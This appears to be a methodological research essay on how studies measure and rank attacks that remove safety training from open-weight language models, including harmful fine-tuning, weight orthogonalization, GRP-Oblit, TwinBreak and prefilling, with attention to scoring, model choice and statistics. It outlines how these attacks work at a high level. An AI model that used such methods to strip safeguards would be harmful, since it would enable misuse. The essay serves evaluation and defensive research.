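Training lengths differ even more than doses. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers tested such defenses, even the best resisted only several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues likewise report that attackers can consistently undo existing defenses within several hundred steps. They trained their own filtered models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, more than 150 times the step limit in TamperBench's weakened attack.

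The number of steps is a poor common unit because the amount of text per step varies. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, or about 30,000 per step. A step on a few short chat exchanges would process far less. Their attacks also tried to add biology knowledge that developers had kept out of the model's training data, while an unalignment attack mostly exposes knowledge the model already has. A model's resistance to 10,000 such steps therefore doesn't show that it would keep refusing harmful requests after 100 steps of jailbreak-tuning.

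### One altered model or the best of many

An attacker who holds the weights can try many settings, so a fair test should allow some search. Researchers can score that search in two ways. They can choose one altered model and report how many requests it answers, or they can keep every altered model and count a request as a success if any of them answers it. The second method is called best-of-N scoring. For n requests and N altered versions,

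best-of-N ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ J(qᵢ, yᵢₖ),

where yᵢₖ is version k's answer to request qᵢ and J is again the grader's verdict (1 for harmful, 0 otherwise). The maximum is 1 as soon as one version succeeds. Suppose one version answers only requests about fraud and another answers only requests about weapons, and each subject makes up half of the test. Either version alone scores 50 percent, but together they score 100 percent.

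Kuo and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after protecting it with SEAM, a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. They orthogonalized each of the 32 layers separately at three strengths, producing 96 versions. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded on three benchmarks. The versions labeled "Chosen" did best on a separate set of validation requests.

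| Benchmark | One random version | One chosen version | Any of five chosen | Any of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 4 | 84 | 95 | 96 |
| BeaverTails | 4 | 58 | 69 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 5 | 8 | 90 | 93 |

On AdvBench, orthogonalization could be reported as succeeding on 4 percent of requests or 96 percent. The 84 percent figure is the most useful for comparing attacks, because it describes a single model that an attacker could find, use and share. On HarmBench, the version that did best in validation succeeded on only 8 percent of requests, so choosing a version on a small sample can yield a very weak one. Allowing five versions raised the result to 90 percent, which suggests that a much better version was among the next four.

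An attacker could do what best-of-N scoring assumes by keeping all 96 versions, sending each request to every one and picking out a useful answer. But that takes more work for every request, and the attacker must be able to recognize a useful answer. Best-of-N scoring also gives the grader 96 chances per request to make a mistake. If the grader wrongly marked one in 200 harmless answers as harmful, and these errors were independent, about 38 percent of requests would count as successes even if no version gave a harmful answer.

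Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the full search may overstate the strength of a single attack, so they also report results for smaller budgets. However, their headline comparison, which ranks orthogonalization far above prefilling, gives the attacks unequal budgets. In prefilling, the attacker writes an agreeable opening and the model continues from it. Prefilling used one fixed opening and succeeded on 7 percent of AdvBench requests against SEAM, slightly better than one random orthogonalized version but far worse than the version chosen in validation. Orthogonalization may still be stronger, but a fair test would also search over openings.

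Their measurements of general ability also don't match the best-of-96 results, because they tested only one selected version, which scored 61.5 percent on MMLU compared with 63.0 percent before the edit. Some of the other 95 versions may be badly damaged, but their successes can still count toward the best-of-96 figure. A fair comparison would pair the selected version's general ability with its own ASR.

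The paper's results for models defended with TAR call for more caution. Two of its tables report the same search over 96 versions, but the ASR on HarmBench is 33 percent in one and 77 percent in the other. On AdvBench, it is 62 and 68 percent. The HarmBench figure of 33 percent is inconsistent with the results for smaller budgets in the second table, where 20 random versions already reach 66 percent. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

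Only the BeaverTails result, 26 percent, is the same in both tables. Even this figure may depend on the grader, because the success rate was 83 percent in a separate experiment with a different grader and a held-out set of BeaverTails requests. It is therefore unclear how well TAR resists orthogonalization.

Hossain and colleagues avoid best-of-N scoring by selecting one altered model from each search and reporting its score. They give most attacks 40 trials, which is the closest any of the three main studies comes to equal effort. But 40 trials don't search every attack equally thoroughly, because an attack with few settings may need only a handful of trials to find a good combination, while one with many settings may need hundreds. A fine-tuning trial also uses far more computation than a weight edit, so an attacker with a fixed budget could try many more edits.

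No single budget is right for every attacker, so researchers can report results at several budgets, as Kuo and colleagues do. An attack that leads at every budget is stronger for most practical purposes. If the ranking changes from one budget to another, the stronger attack depends on which budget the attacker has.

### A reporting standard

These cases suggest what a paper should report when it claims that one attack is stronger than another:

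- Which rivals it tested, which leading ones it left out, and why.
- The exact original model behind every altered model, including its release date, and who made the alteration. If the altered models came from public downloads, the paper should include the researchers' own version for at least some of them.
- How many settings the researchers tried for each attack, what rule they used to choose among them, and whether they chose on the same requests that they used for the final score.
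- The number of harmful examples, their share of the training data, and the length of training in both steps and tokens. If the data include harmless examples, a control model trained on those alone.
- The success rate of one altered model chosen in advance, together with that model's general abilities. Any best-of-N result should appear separately, with N stated and with the same number of attempts for the rival attacks and the original model.
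- A check that each rival attack reproduces its inventors' published result on at least one model they used.

Most of this requires no new experiments, because researchers already have the information. The reproduction check takes extra work, but it can catch a faulty baseline before it affects the whole ranking. If Russinovich and colleagues had reported a reproduction check for TwinBreak, readers could tell whether its failure on Gemma 3 12B came from the attack itself or from how the researchers ran it.

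## How does the choice of models affect the result?

Russinovich and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack, GRP-Oblit, raised the average attack success rate (ASR) of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from about 3 to 80 percent, and that of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from about 59 to 80 percent. (These are recalculated means of the five safety benchmarks.) The altered models look about equally harmful, but the attack changed GPT-OSS-20B far more.

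### How safe the original model was

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, measure the change by subtracting a model's harmfulness score before fine-tuning from its score afterwards. Applied to the ASR, this gives

gain = ASR after the attack − ASR before the attack.

The table shows the gain from GRP-Oblit on five of the 15 models, recalculated from the results of Russinovich and colleagues. The last column shows the gain divided by the largest possible gain, which is 100 minus the original ASR.

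| Model | Original ASR (%) | ASR after GRP-Oblit (%) | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.7 | 85.4 | 74.7 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.7 | 87.0 | 68.3 | 84 |
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 41.0 | 89.7 | 48.7 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 58.6 | 79.5 | 20.9 | 50 |

Across all 15 models, the original ASR ranges from 3 to 59 percent, while the ASR after GRP-Oblit ranges from 78 to 92 percent. The correlation between the two is only −0.17, so a model's original safety is a poor predictor of how harmful it becomes. The original ASR and the gain have a correlation of −0.98, so ranking these models by gain is almost the same as ranking them by original safety. A researcher could therefore report large gains for almost any effective attack by choosing models that refuse well.

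Final harmfulness is the better measure of what an attacker ends up with. *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a paper from the research group FAR.AI, advises companies and policymakers to treat releasing any fine-tunable model as releasing its "evil twin", which is equally capable and will serve any malicious purpose. On this view, the original model's refusals hardly matter because an attacker can remove them.

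Gain, the increase in the rate of harmful answers after an attack, is a better measure of the attack's contribution than the final rate. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already gives harmful answers to more than half of the benchmark requests before the attack, so the attack adds fewer than 30 percentage points to reach the final rate of 80 percent. Gain also makes it easier to see whether safety training had any effect before the attack.

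The two measures always rank attacks on a single model in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when researchers compare results from different models. On GPT-OSS-20B, for example, GRP-Oblit scores 80.5 percent and weight orthogonalization scores 76.0 percent. Subtracting 2.7 points from both scores leaves the 4.5-point gap unchanged.

An attack's "gain" can mean a difference or a proportion. Halloran reports the percentage by which refusals fall. Jailbreak-tuning lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-14B by 29.7 percentage points and that of DeepSeek's Llama 8B by 23.7 points. As percentages of the original rates, the reductions are 36.9% and 52.1%, so the Llama model shows the larger drop. A paper should therefore give the original score next to any measure of change.

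### Model family and training stage

Hossain and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions. The table gives average scores from the small StrongREJECT grader after the deliberate attacks.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
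| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

Post-trained Qwen3 models ended up less harmful than their base versions at every size, while post-trained Llama 3 models ended up more harmful. Depending on the family, a researcher who tested only one could conclude that post-training protects a model against tampering or that it makes tampering worse. The pattern is the same with the rubric-based grader, but the differences in both families are small at 8 billion parameters.

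Hossain and colleagues explain the contrast by looking at refusals and answer quality separately. After the attacks, post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused 15 percent of requests, compared with 9 percent for the base version. Its answers were also slightly less specific (4.60 versus 4.76 out of 5) and less convincing (4.51 versus 4.65). Putting these averages into the StrongREJECT formula gives about 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model, which matches the reported scores. In this formula, the difference in refusals accounts for roughly three-fifths of the gap and answer quality for the rest. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates are nearly equal (11 and 10 percent), and the gap comes mostly from answer quality.

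After the attacks, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B both had a refusal rate of 10 percent, but the post-trained version gave slightly better answers. The researchers suggest that instruction training taught Llama to give useful answers and that this skill survived the attack. This explanation is less complete for the 1-billion-parameter model, because its base version also refused more often than its post-trained version (20 percent compared with 12).

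A grader could easily count some of a base model's non-answers as refusals, although no safety training produced them. The researchers read ten answers from the original Llama 3 1B base model and found that nine continued the user's request instead of replying to it. After low-rank fine-tuning on harmful examples, two of ten still did so.

Gain, the increase in score after an attack, is misleading for base models. Mistral 7B's base version scored 0.31 on StrongREJECT before any attack, compared with 0.64 for its instruction-tuned version. Hossain and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the base model's poor instruction following. Harmful fine-tuning teaches such a model to answer questions, so part of its gain does not come from removing safety training.

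The Qwen3 result is harder to explain. Five of ten answers from the original post-trained Qwen3-4B were incoherent. This is strange for a working chat model and might reflect how the researchers prompted it. Its base version refused four of ten requests before any attack, while neither of the two Llama base models whose answers they read refused any. The training data for Qwen's base models may therefore have included some refusals, but Alibaba has not published enough about its safety training to settle this.

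It can be unclear whether a study used a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Halloran lists Qwen2.5-14B as instruction-tuned, but the listed name lacks the word "Instruct", which Alibaba puts in the names of its post-trained Qwen2.5 models. The listed model scored 54.6 percent on IFEval, while the Instruct version scored 79.1 percent in tests by Russinovich and colleagues. If Halloran used the base model, one of the three models the study treats as ordinary chat models had not been through the usual safety training.

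### Model size

Nearly all of the evidence in the three main studies comes from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. The largest model in *Token Buncher*, which compares reinforcement learning directly with supervised fine-tuning, has 8 billion.

Very small models can appear resistant because they write poor answers. After the deliberate attacks, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B refused at similar rates (12 and 10 percent), but the smaller model averaged 0.76 on the StrongREJECT rubric and the larger one averaged 0.84. Hossain and colleagues attribute this gap to the smaller model's lower capability.

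Model size seems to matter little between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Russinovich and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each pairing a 7 or 8 billion parameter model with a 14 billion parameter model from the same series. After GRP-Oblit, the larger model had a higher average ASR in three pairs and a lower one in two, with a mean difference of 3 points (recalculated). Most of that difference comes from the Ministral reasoning models and the DeepSeek versions of Qwen.

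Bowen and colleagues cover a much wider range, with 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight series. They fine-tuned each model on mostly harmless data in which up to 2 percent of the examples were harmful, and fitted an equation of the form

gain = α + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters and α varies with the model series and the share of harmful data. For training on harmful requests and answers, β was 0.063 with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gains about 0.15 more in StrongREJECT score.

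The researchers conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but the larger increase in harmfulness may partly reflect how safe these models were before fine-tuning. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, found that larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers before any attack, and suggests that this may be because organizations that can afford large models can also afford more safety work. If the larger models in the fine-tuning study also started out safer, their harmfulness could increase more without ending up higher than that of smaller models. The study's equation adjusts for the model series but not for each model's original score.

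Larger models may also learn more from each example, as Bowen and colleagues acknowledge. That would matter much more with only 100 harmful examples than with thousands. A size trend in their experiment may therefore not hold for attackers who train only on harmful data.

The trend went the other way in Gemma 2, where the larger models gained less, so studying that series alone would have suggested that size protects a model. The researchers noticed this only after seeing the results, and a series picked out for looking unusual will often look less unusual in new data, so they used a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates toward the average. After the correction, they still put the probability of a reversed trend at 96 percent. They also note that Gemma 2 2B was unusually vulnerable for its size, which could produce the same slope even if the larger models were ordinary.

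For attacks that use only harmful data, the best evidence on models above 20 billion parameters comes from preliminary trials by Hossain and colleagues. Low-rank fine-tuning scored 0.86 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.81 on Qwen3-8B, and 0.93 on Llama 3 70B Instruct, compared with 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter version. It scored higher on the larger models even though the researchers tried 30 settings on them instead of 40 and used 64 harmful examples instead of 1,350. This is fairly good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model.

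These trials are poor evidence that larger models are easier to attack. They cover only two models, the smaller training set came from a different source, and the researchers do not report how much general ability the larger models lost. Better answers could also explain the higher scores, as they do for the smallest Qwen models.

Nikolić and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to refuse questions, then used fine-tuning to remove the refusals. The model kept most of its accuracy on both mathematics and hazardous-knowledge questions. However, the researchers had added the refusals through their own supervised training, which may be easier to undo than a developer's full safety training.

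Model size doesn't show a clear effect in harmless fine-tuning either. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports StrongREJECT scores of 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B Instruct and 0.224 for the 32-billion-parameter version after training on ordinary instructions, a difference smaller than the uncertainty given for the larger model. But pruning the models before this training lowered the resulting score by 59 percent at 14 billion parameters and only 32 percent at 32 billion. A protection that works on a small model may therefore be less effective on a larger one.

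Fine-tuning also removes safeguards from commercial models, as it did with GPT-4o in the earlier work that Halloran followed. *Jailbreak-Tuning* reports the same for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and suggests that newer models are becoming more vulnerable. These models are probably larger than most of the open ones tested, but their developers don't publish their sizes, so they can't help show how vulnerability changes with size.

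The largest open-weight models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. GPT-OSS-20B uses this design too, and both GRP-Oblit and orthogonalization sharply raised its ASR.

Attacks may behave differently on much larger mixture-of-experts models. The LessWrong post *white box attacks on the best open weight model* describes attempts to steer Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 by adding vectors to its internal activations. The author tried several ways of finding the vectors at every layer. The vectors were extremely effective at removing political bias in favor of the Chinese Communist Party, but much less effective at removing refusals. This suggests that methods based on a refusal direction may need more work on such a model. It doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 would resist fine-tuning, because steering doesn't alter the weights and the author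 used only methods that need little compute.

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. The trade publication Forkast describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a download of about 1.56 terabytes. It adds that, according to earlier research, a little fine-tuning can remove such a model's safety training. That may well be true, but Kimi K3 is 140 times the size of the largest model in the Microsoft study. Holding its weights in memory would take about 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, and training would need more. The cost of an attack could therefore rule out many attackers even if the method still works.

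### Missing combinations

A study can also favor an attack by leaving out models on which the attack would have failed. TwinBreak's average in the Microsoft study excludes GPT-OSS-20B and the four Ministral 3 models because TwinBreak's published code doesn't support them. Orthogonalization did worst on the four Ministral models, each of which lost most of its score on grade-school mathematics. TwinBreak might have done better or worse on them.

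Whether to count an unsupported model as a failure depends on the attacker in question. Someone who can only run published code can't use TwinBreak on Ministral 3. A skilled attacker could adapt the code, and for that attacker the result is unknown. Entering a zero would treat a limit of the software as a property of the model.

Missing results are most misleading when the outcome being measured is what causes them to be missing. Bowen and colleagues could not report how GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini responded to one harmful dataset because OpenAI's moderation system detected harmful behavior in the fine-tuned models and disabled them. Counting these models as resistant would have reversed the result, since they were excluded for behaving harmfully.

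In TamperBench's larger-model trials, Hossain and colleagues ran jailbreak-tuning on Qwen3-32B but not on Llama 3 70B. Jailbreak-tuning's lead over low-rank fine-tuning was smaller on the larger Qwen model, but they can't tell whether the same is true of the larger Llama model.

### Related models in a sample

The 15 models in the Microsoft study come from five families. Six are Qwen models or versions of them that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training an existing model on the outputs of a stronger one. Four are Ministral models, two are based on Llama, two are based on Gemma, and one is GPT-OSS-20B. In TamperBench, 11 of the 21 models are Llama 3 models. Halloran's study uses three pairs of related models.

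Related models often respond similarly to attacks. The table shows how the ranking in the Microsoft study changes with model lineage. It gives recalculated average ASRs in percent for the four Qwen models that Alibaba released and the four Ministral models.

| Models | GRP-Oblit | Orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| Four Qwen models | 84.2 | 89.8 |
| Four Ministral models | 87.5 | 62.6 |

Orthogonalization had the higher ASR on all four Qwen models and the lower ASR on all four Ministral models. Multiplying ASR by normalized utility doesn't change the order of the averages in either family. A study of only Qwen models would therefore have ranked orthogonalization first. Part of the difference between families probably comes from the quality of the downloaded Ministral edits, but related models share that problem too.

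Four similar results from one lineage are weaker evidence than four from different lineages. If n models form groups of m relatives, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated models. With 15 models in groups of three and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is 7.5 models. The real groups are unequal and nobody has measured the correlation, so this is only a rough guide.

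Bowen and colleagues allow for some of this dependence when they calculate standard errors, but their paper is inconsistent about how. They describe grouping results by model in the main text and by series in the caption to the results. Either grouping accounts for repeated tests of the same model, but only grouping by series also accounts for similarities between related models. However, eight series are few for a reliable estimate.

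Related models are still useful for controlled comparisons. The instruct and reasoning versions of Ministral 3 14B are the same size and come from the same developer, so they are better suited to studying the effect of reasoning training than two unrelated models. But their results shouldn't count as independent evidence about which attack is strongest.

### Choosing the models in advance

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by settling on a list of models before they run any attack. They should base the list on the claim they want to make. For a claim about open-weight chat models in general, they could choose a smaller and a larger model from each of the six developers in the Microsoft study (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI). If one developer's model is distilled from another's, they should count both as one lineage or choose a model with a separate origin.

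Researchers should then measure the attack success rate (ASR) of every original model to check that the list includes both models that refuse well and models that often comply. These measurements don't show which attack will be strongest, so researchers can still replace a model at this stage under a rule they wrote down beforehand. Base models belong in a separate group, since a low ASR may mean only that they can't follow instructions.

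Briefly testing each attack's code on every model would reveal unsupported combinations early enough to adapt the code or choose another model. If some combinations still don't work, the researchers should report them and compare attacks only on models where all of those attacks could run.

Testing 40 settings for each combination of twelve models and five attacks would take 2,400 runs, and 40 settings is probably too many for the largest models. Researchers could try ten settings on those and also report the best of ten for smaller models in the same families, so that the difference in the number of settings isn't mistaken for an effect of model size. At least one of the larger models should use a mixture of experts.

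Finally, the researchers should write down which subgroups they intend to compare, such as small and large models or instruct and reasoning models. They can still report an unexpected pattern like the one in Gemma 2, but they should label it as found afterwards and test it on models outside the original list.

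## What does an average across models hide?

Two attacks can have similar mean scores but perform very differently on individual models. Russinovich and colleagues reported mean Overall Scores of 81 percent for GRP-Oblit, 79 percent for GRP-Oblit-1 and 69 percent for weight orthogonalization. They also published the results of all 15 models on all 11 benchmarks, so readers can check how much each model contributes to these means.

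### Recalculating the scores

The paper doesn't fully state its averaging rule, so the recalculation multiplies the mean of the five attack success rates (ASRs) by the mean of the six utility ratios.

For example, the orthogonalized Qwen3-8B has ASRs of 99.5, 98.3, 98.0, 94.0 and 74.9 percent, which average 92.9 percent. Its utility ratios average 1.006, so its Overall Score is 0.935.

The table gives the result for every model, with the highest score in bold. TwinBreak, the pruning attack, has results for only ten models.

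| Model | GRP-Oblit | GRP-Oblit-1 | Orthogonalization | TwinBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 0.82 | 0.71 | **0.86** | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 0.77 | **0.79** | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | **0.85** | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | **0.86** | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | **0.84** | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.78 | – |
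| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | **0.89** | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.54 | – |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | **0.75** | 0.73 | 0.54 | – |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | **0.89** | 0.87 | 0.21 | – |
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | **0.81** | 0.80 | 0.25 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | **0.82** | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.82 | 0.86 | **0.89** | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.88 | 0.76 | **0.94** | 0.23 |
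| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.83 | **0.91** | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The means are in the same order as the published ones and all within three points of them, where a point is 0.01 of the Overall Score. This rule puts GRP-Oblit 15 points ahead of orthogonalization, compared with 12 under the researchers' rule.

GRP-Oblit led orthogonalization by 15 points on average, but its lead was close to that on few individual models. Orthogonalization scored 4 to 7 points higher on DeepSeek's Llama 8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and its 0.94 on Qwen3-8B is the highest score in the table. GRP-Oblit led by 1 to 12 points on six other models, and by 22 to 68 points on Llama 3.1 8B and the four Ministral models.

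### Leaving models out

The four Ministral models account for 82 percent of GRP-Oblit's total lead over orthogonalization. They are worth examining separately because their orthogonalized versions were public downloads of doubtful quality, two of which could barely write useful text. The orthogonalized Ministral 3 14B Reasoning scored 0.25, while the unattacked original scored 0.41.

The next table shows how the means change with the set of models.

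| Models included | GRP-Oblit | GRP-Oblit-1 | Orthogonalization | TwinBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.69 | – |
| 11, without Ministral | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | – |
| 10 that TwinBreak supports | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 7 of those 10, without TwinBreak's three worst | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Without the Ministral models, GRP-Oblit-1's 12-point lead over orthogonalization disappears, and the full GRP-Oblit method's lead shrinks from 15 points to 4. More than half of that 4-point lead comes from Llama 3.1 8B. If that model is also excluded, GRP-Oblit leads by less than 2 points and orthogonalization moves ahead of GRP-Oblit-1.

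Dropping only the models on which one method failed always makes that method look better. A fairer check leaves out each model family in turn, counting DeepSeek's models with the Llama or Qwen models they derive from. GRP-Oblit's lead is then 4 points without Ministral, 25 without Qwen, and about 16 without any one of Llama, Gemma or GPT-OSS. GRP-Oblit leads every time, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how many Qwen and Ministral models the researchers included.

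TwinBreak's mean of 0.60 hides a similar split. It scored 0.68 to 0.78 on seven models and 0.23 to 0.31 on the other three. The low scores also have different causes. TwinBreak's Overall Score was about 0.24 on both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. On Gemma, it preserved 97 percent of the model's utility but hardly raised the ASR, while on Qwen it destroyed more than half of the measured utility.

Krauß and colleagues reported that TwinBreak had high success rates on four models with minimal loss of utility. Its seven better results in the Microsoft study roughly match that report, although the attack usually reduced those models' utility by about 7 to 17 percent. Even on these seven models, TwinBreak scored an average of 8 points lower than GRP-Oblit. It scored higher only on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, by less than a point.

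### Consistency as a result

There is a good case for keeping the failures in the average, because an attacker wants to unalign a particular model, and a method that fails on four models out of 15 is less useful than its best results suggest. Russinovich and colleagues present the small variation in GRP-Oblit's scores as a separate finding, and the recalculation supports them. GRP-Oblit never scored below 0.75, while orthogonalization did so on seven models.

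GRP-Oblit is more consistent than orthogonalization with or without the Ministral models. Across all 15 models, the standard deviation is 0.04 for GRP-Oblit and 0.22 for orthogonalization. Without the Ministral models, the values are 0.03 and 0.10.

Orthogonalization gives uneven results even when one researcher makes all the edits with the same tool. When Young edited eight models with the searching tool, the shift in their predictions on harmless prompts ranged from 0.043 to 1.646. Young considers a shift below 0.1 excellent and one above 1 substantial. Some of the unevenness in the Microsoft study therefore probably comes from the method and not just from the downloads. The software can also fail to run. One of Young's four tools worked on only 5 of 16 models.

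On the other hand, Russinovich and colleagues tuned GRP-Oblit for each model family, which would make any attack more consistent. To match GRP-Oblit's overall mean, orthogonalization would have needed to average 0.94 on the four Ministral models, which is as high as its best score on any model. Better edits alone would therefore probably have narrowed the gap without closing it.

### Equal averages with opposite patterns

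In Halloran's study, jailbreak-tuning cut refusals by 53.8 percent on average and orthogonalization cut them by 51.8 percent (both recalculated). The averages are nearly equal, but orthogonalization cut refusals more on the ordinary models, while jailbreak-tuning cut them more on the reasoning models.

Halloran chose each reasoning model as the counterpart of one of the ordinary models, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows orthogonalization's reduction in refusals minus jailbreak-tuning's, in percentage points. A positive number means orthogonalization reduced refusals more.

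| Pair | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −14.1 | −44.1 | −30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.2 | −9.8 | −25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +35.3 | +5.7 | −29.6 |

Orthogonalization lost 25 to 30 points relative to jailbreak-tuning in every pair, so the pattern doesn't come only from Qwen3-4B Thinking, although that model has the largest gap between the two attacks. The pattern also holds when reductions in the refusal rate are measured in percentage points instead of as percentages of the original rate. The change is then 20 to 26 points in each pair.

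However, the better attack switches only in the Llama pair. Jailbreak-tuning did better on both versions of Qwen3-4B, and orthogonalization did better on both 14-billion-parameter models. For choosing an attack on one of these models, results for related models would be more useful than the averages for ordinary and reasoning models.

Three pairs are also too few to establish a rule about reasoning models. DeepSeek's two models refused less than half of the requests before the attacks, which left less room for the attacks to differ. In the Microsoft study, orthogonalization scored about as well on DeepSeek's three reasoning models (mean 0.78) as on the other models outside the Ministral family (0.81).

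### Spread and uncertainty

Russinovich and colleagues' chart of mean Overall Scores includes bars that show the standard deviation. This measures how much an attack's results differ from model to model. It doesn't directly show how precisely the researchers have estimated the mean, which is the job of the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation / √n,

where n is the number of models. For orthogonalization, the standard deviation of 0.22 gives a standard error of 0.06. Testing more models of the same kinds would make the standard error smaller but would leave the standard deviation about the same.

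A standard error only makes sense if the tested cases represent some larger group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The same reasoning can apply to models, with the 15 in the Microsoft study representing open-weight chat models of similar size. They were not chosen at random, so the resulting standard errors are a rough guide.

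A comparison of two attacks should use the difference between their results on each model, dᵢ. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n. Miller recommends this paired method for comparing models on the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models and taking differences removes that shared difficulty.

Pairing brings no such benefit in the Microsoft study. The scores of GRP-Oblit and orthogonalization are almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so the models that were hard for one attack were not especially hard for the other. The standard error of GRP-Oblit's lead is about 0.06 with or without pairing. The lead is 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.27. Without the Ministral models, the lead is 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.10, so the remaining data don't establish which attack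 is stronger on average.

Pairing helps far more with Halloran's results. Orthogonalization's average 28-point loss on reasoning models has a standard error of about 20 points when treating the six models as unrelated, but less than 2 points when comparing each model with its counterpart. With only three pairs, the smaller standard error is very uncertain, but the agreement between the pairs is still informative.

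### Resampling by family

The interval from 0.02 to 0.27 treats the 15 models as independent, although related models often respond alike. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. Applied to model families, it is

SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄))²],

where c runs over the families and d̄ is the mean difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them. If relatives deviate in different directions, their deviations cancel, and if they deviate in the same direction, they accumulate.

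GRP-Oblit's lead was below average on all six Qwen models and above average on all four Ministral models, so the deviations within each family accumulate. Clustering the models by family gives a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.06 if they are treated as independent, so the 15-point lead is only about one and a half standard errors above zero. Miller found a larger effect in a reading test with several questions on each passage, where clustering tripled the standard error.

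The bootstrap also estimates the uncertainty, by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results and recalculating the mean. When results are related, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole clusters instead of single results. For the Microsoft study, this means drawing five families at a time, with repeats allowed. In the middle 95 percent of the possible draws, GRP-Oblit leads by 0.01 to 0.37.

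About a third of those draws contain no Ministral model, and in them the lead never exceeds about 0.10. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the bootstrap resamples only five families. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that bootstrap intervals understated the uncertainty with only three training runs.

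A statistical model could estimate the effects of attack and model family together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes one for groups of related questions, in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect for the language model, a random effect for the question group, and noise. A similar model could be used here, with attacks in place of language models and model families in place of question groups. But a single effect per family would fit these results badly, because the Ministral models had low scores after orthogonalization and high scores after GRP-Oblit.

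### Sources of error that the table can't show

Each result also contains error from the choice of test requests. Two of the five safety benchmarks have only 100 requests, and the average ASR of a single altered model has a standard error of roughly one percentage point. GRP-Oblit's leads on Qwen2.5-7B (0.6 points) and DeepSeek's Qwen 7B (2.1 points) are therefore too small to be clear wins. A paired analysis of individual requests might show whether GRP-Oblit is stronger on these models, but it would require the verdict on every answer, and the paper reports only totals.

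Training adds another source of error because GRP-Oblit samples answers at random as it trains, so a second run on the same model would give a somewhat different result. Russinovich and colleagues don't report repeated runs. In other kinds of reinforcement learning, this variation can be large enough to change rankings. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that one published comparison had probably ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. They needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate median scores with little uncertainty.

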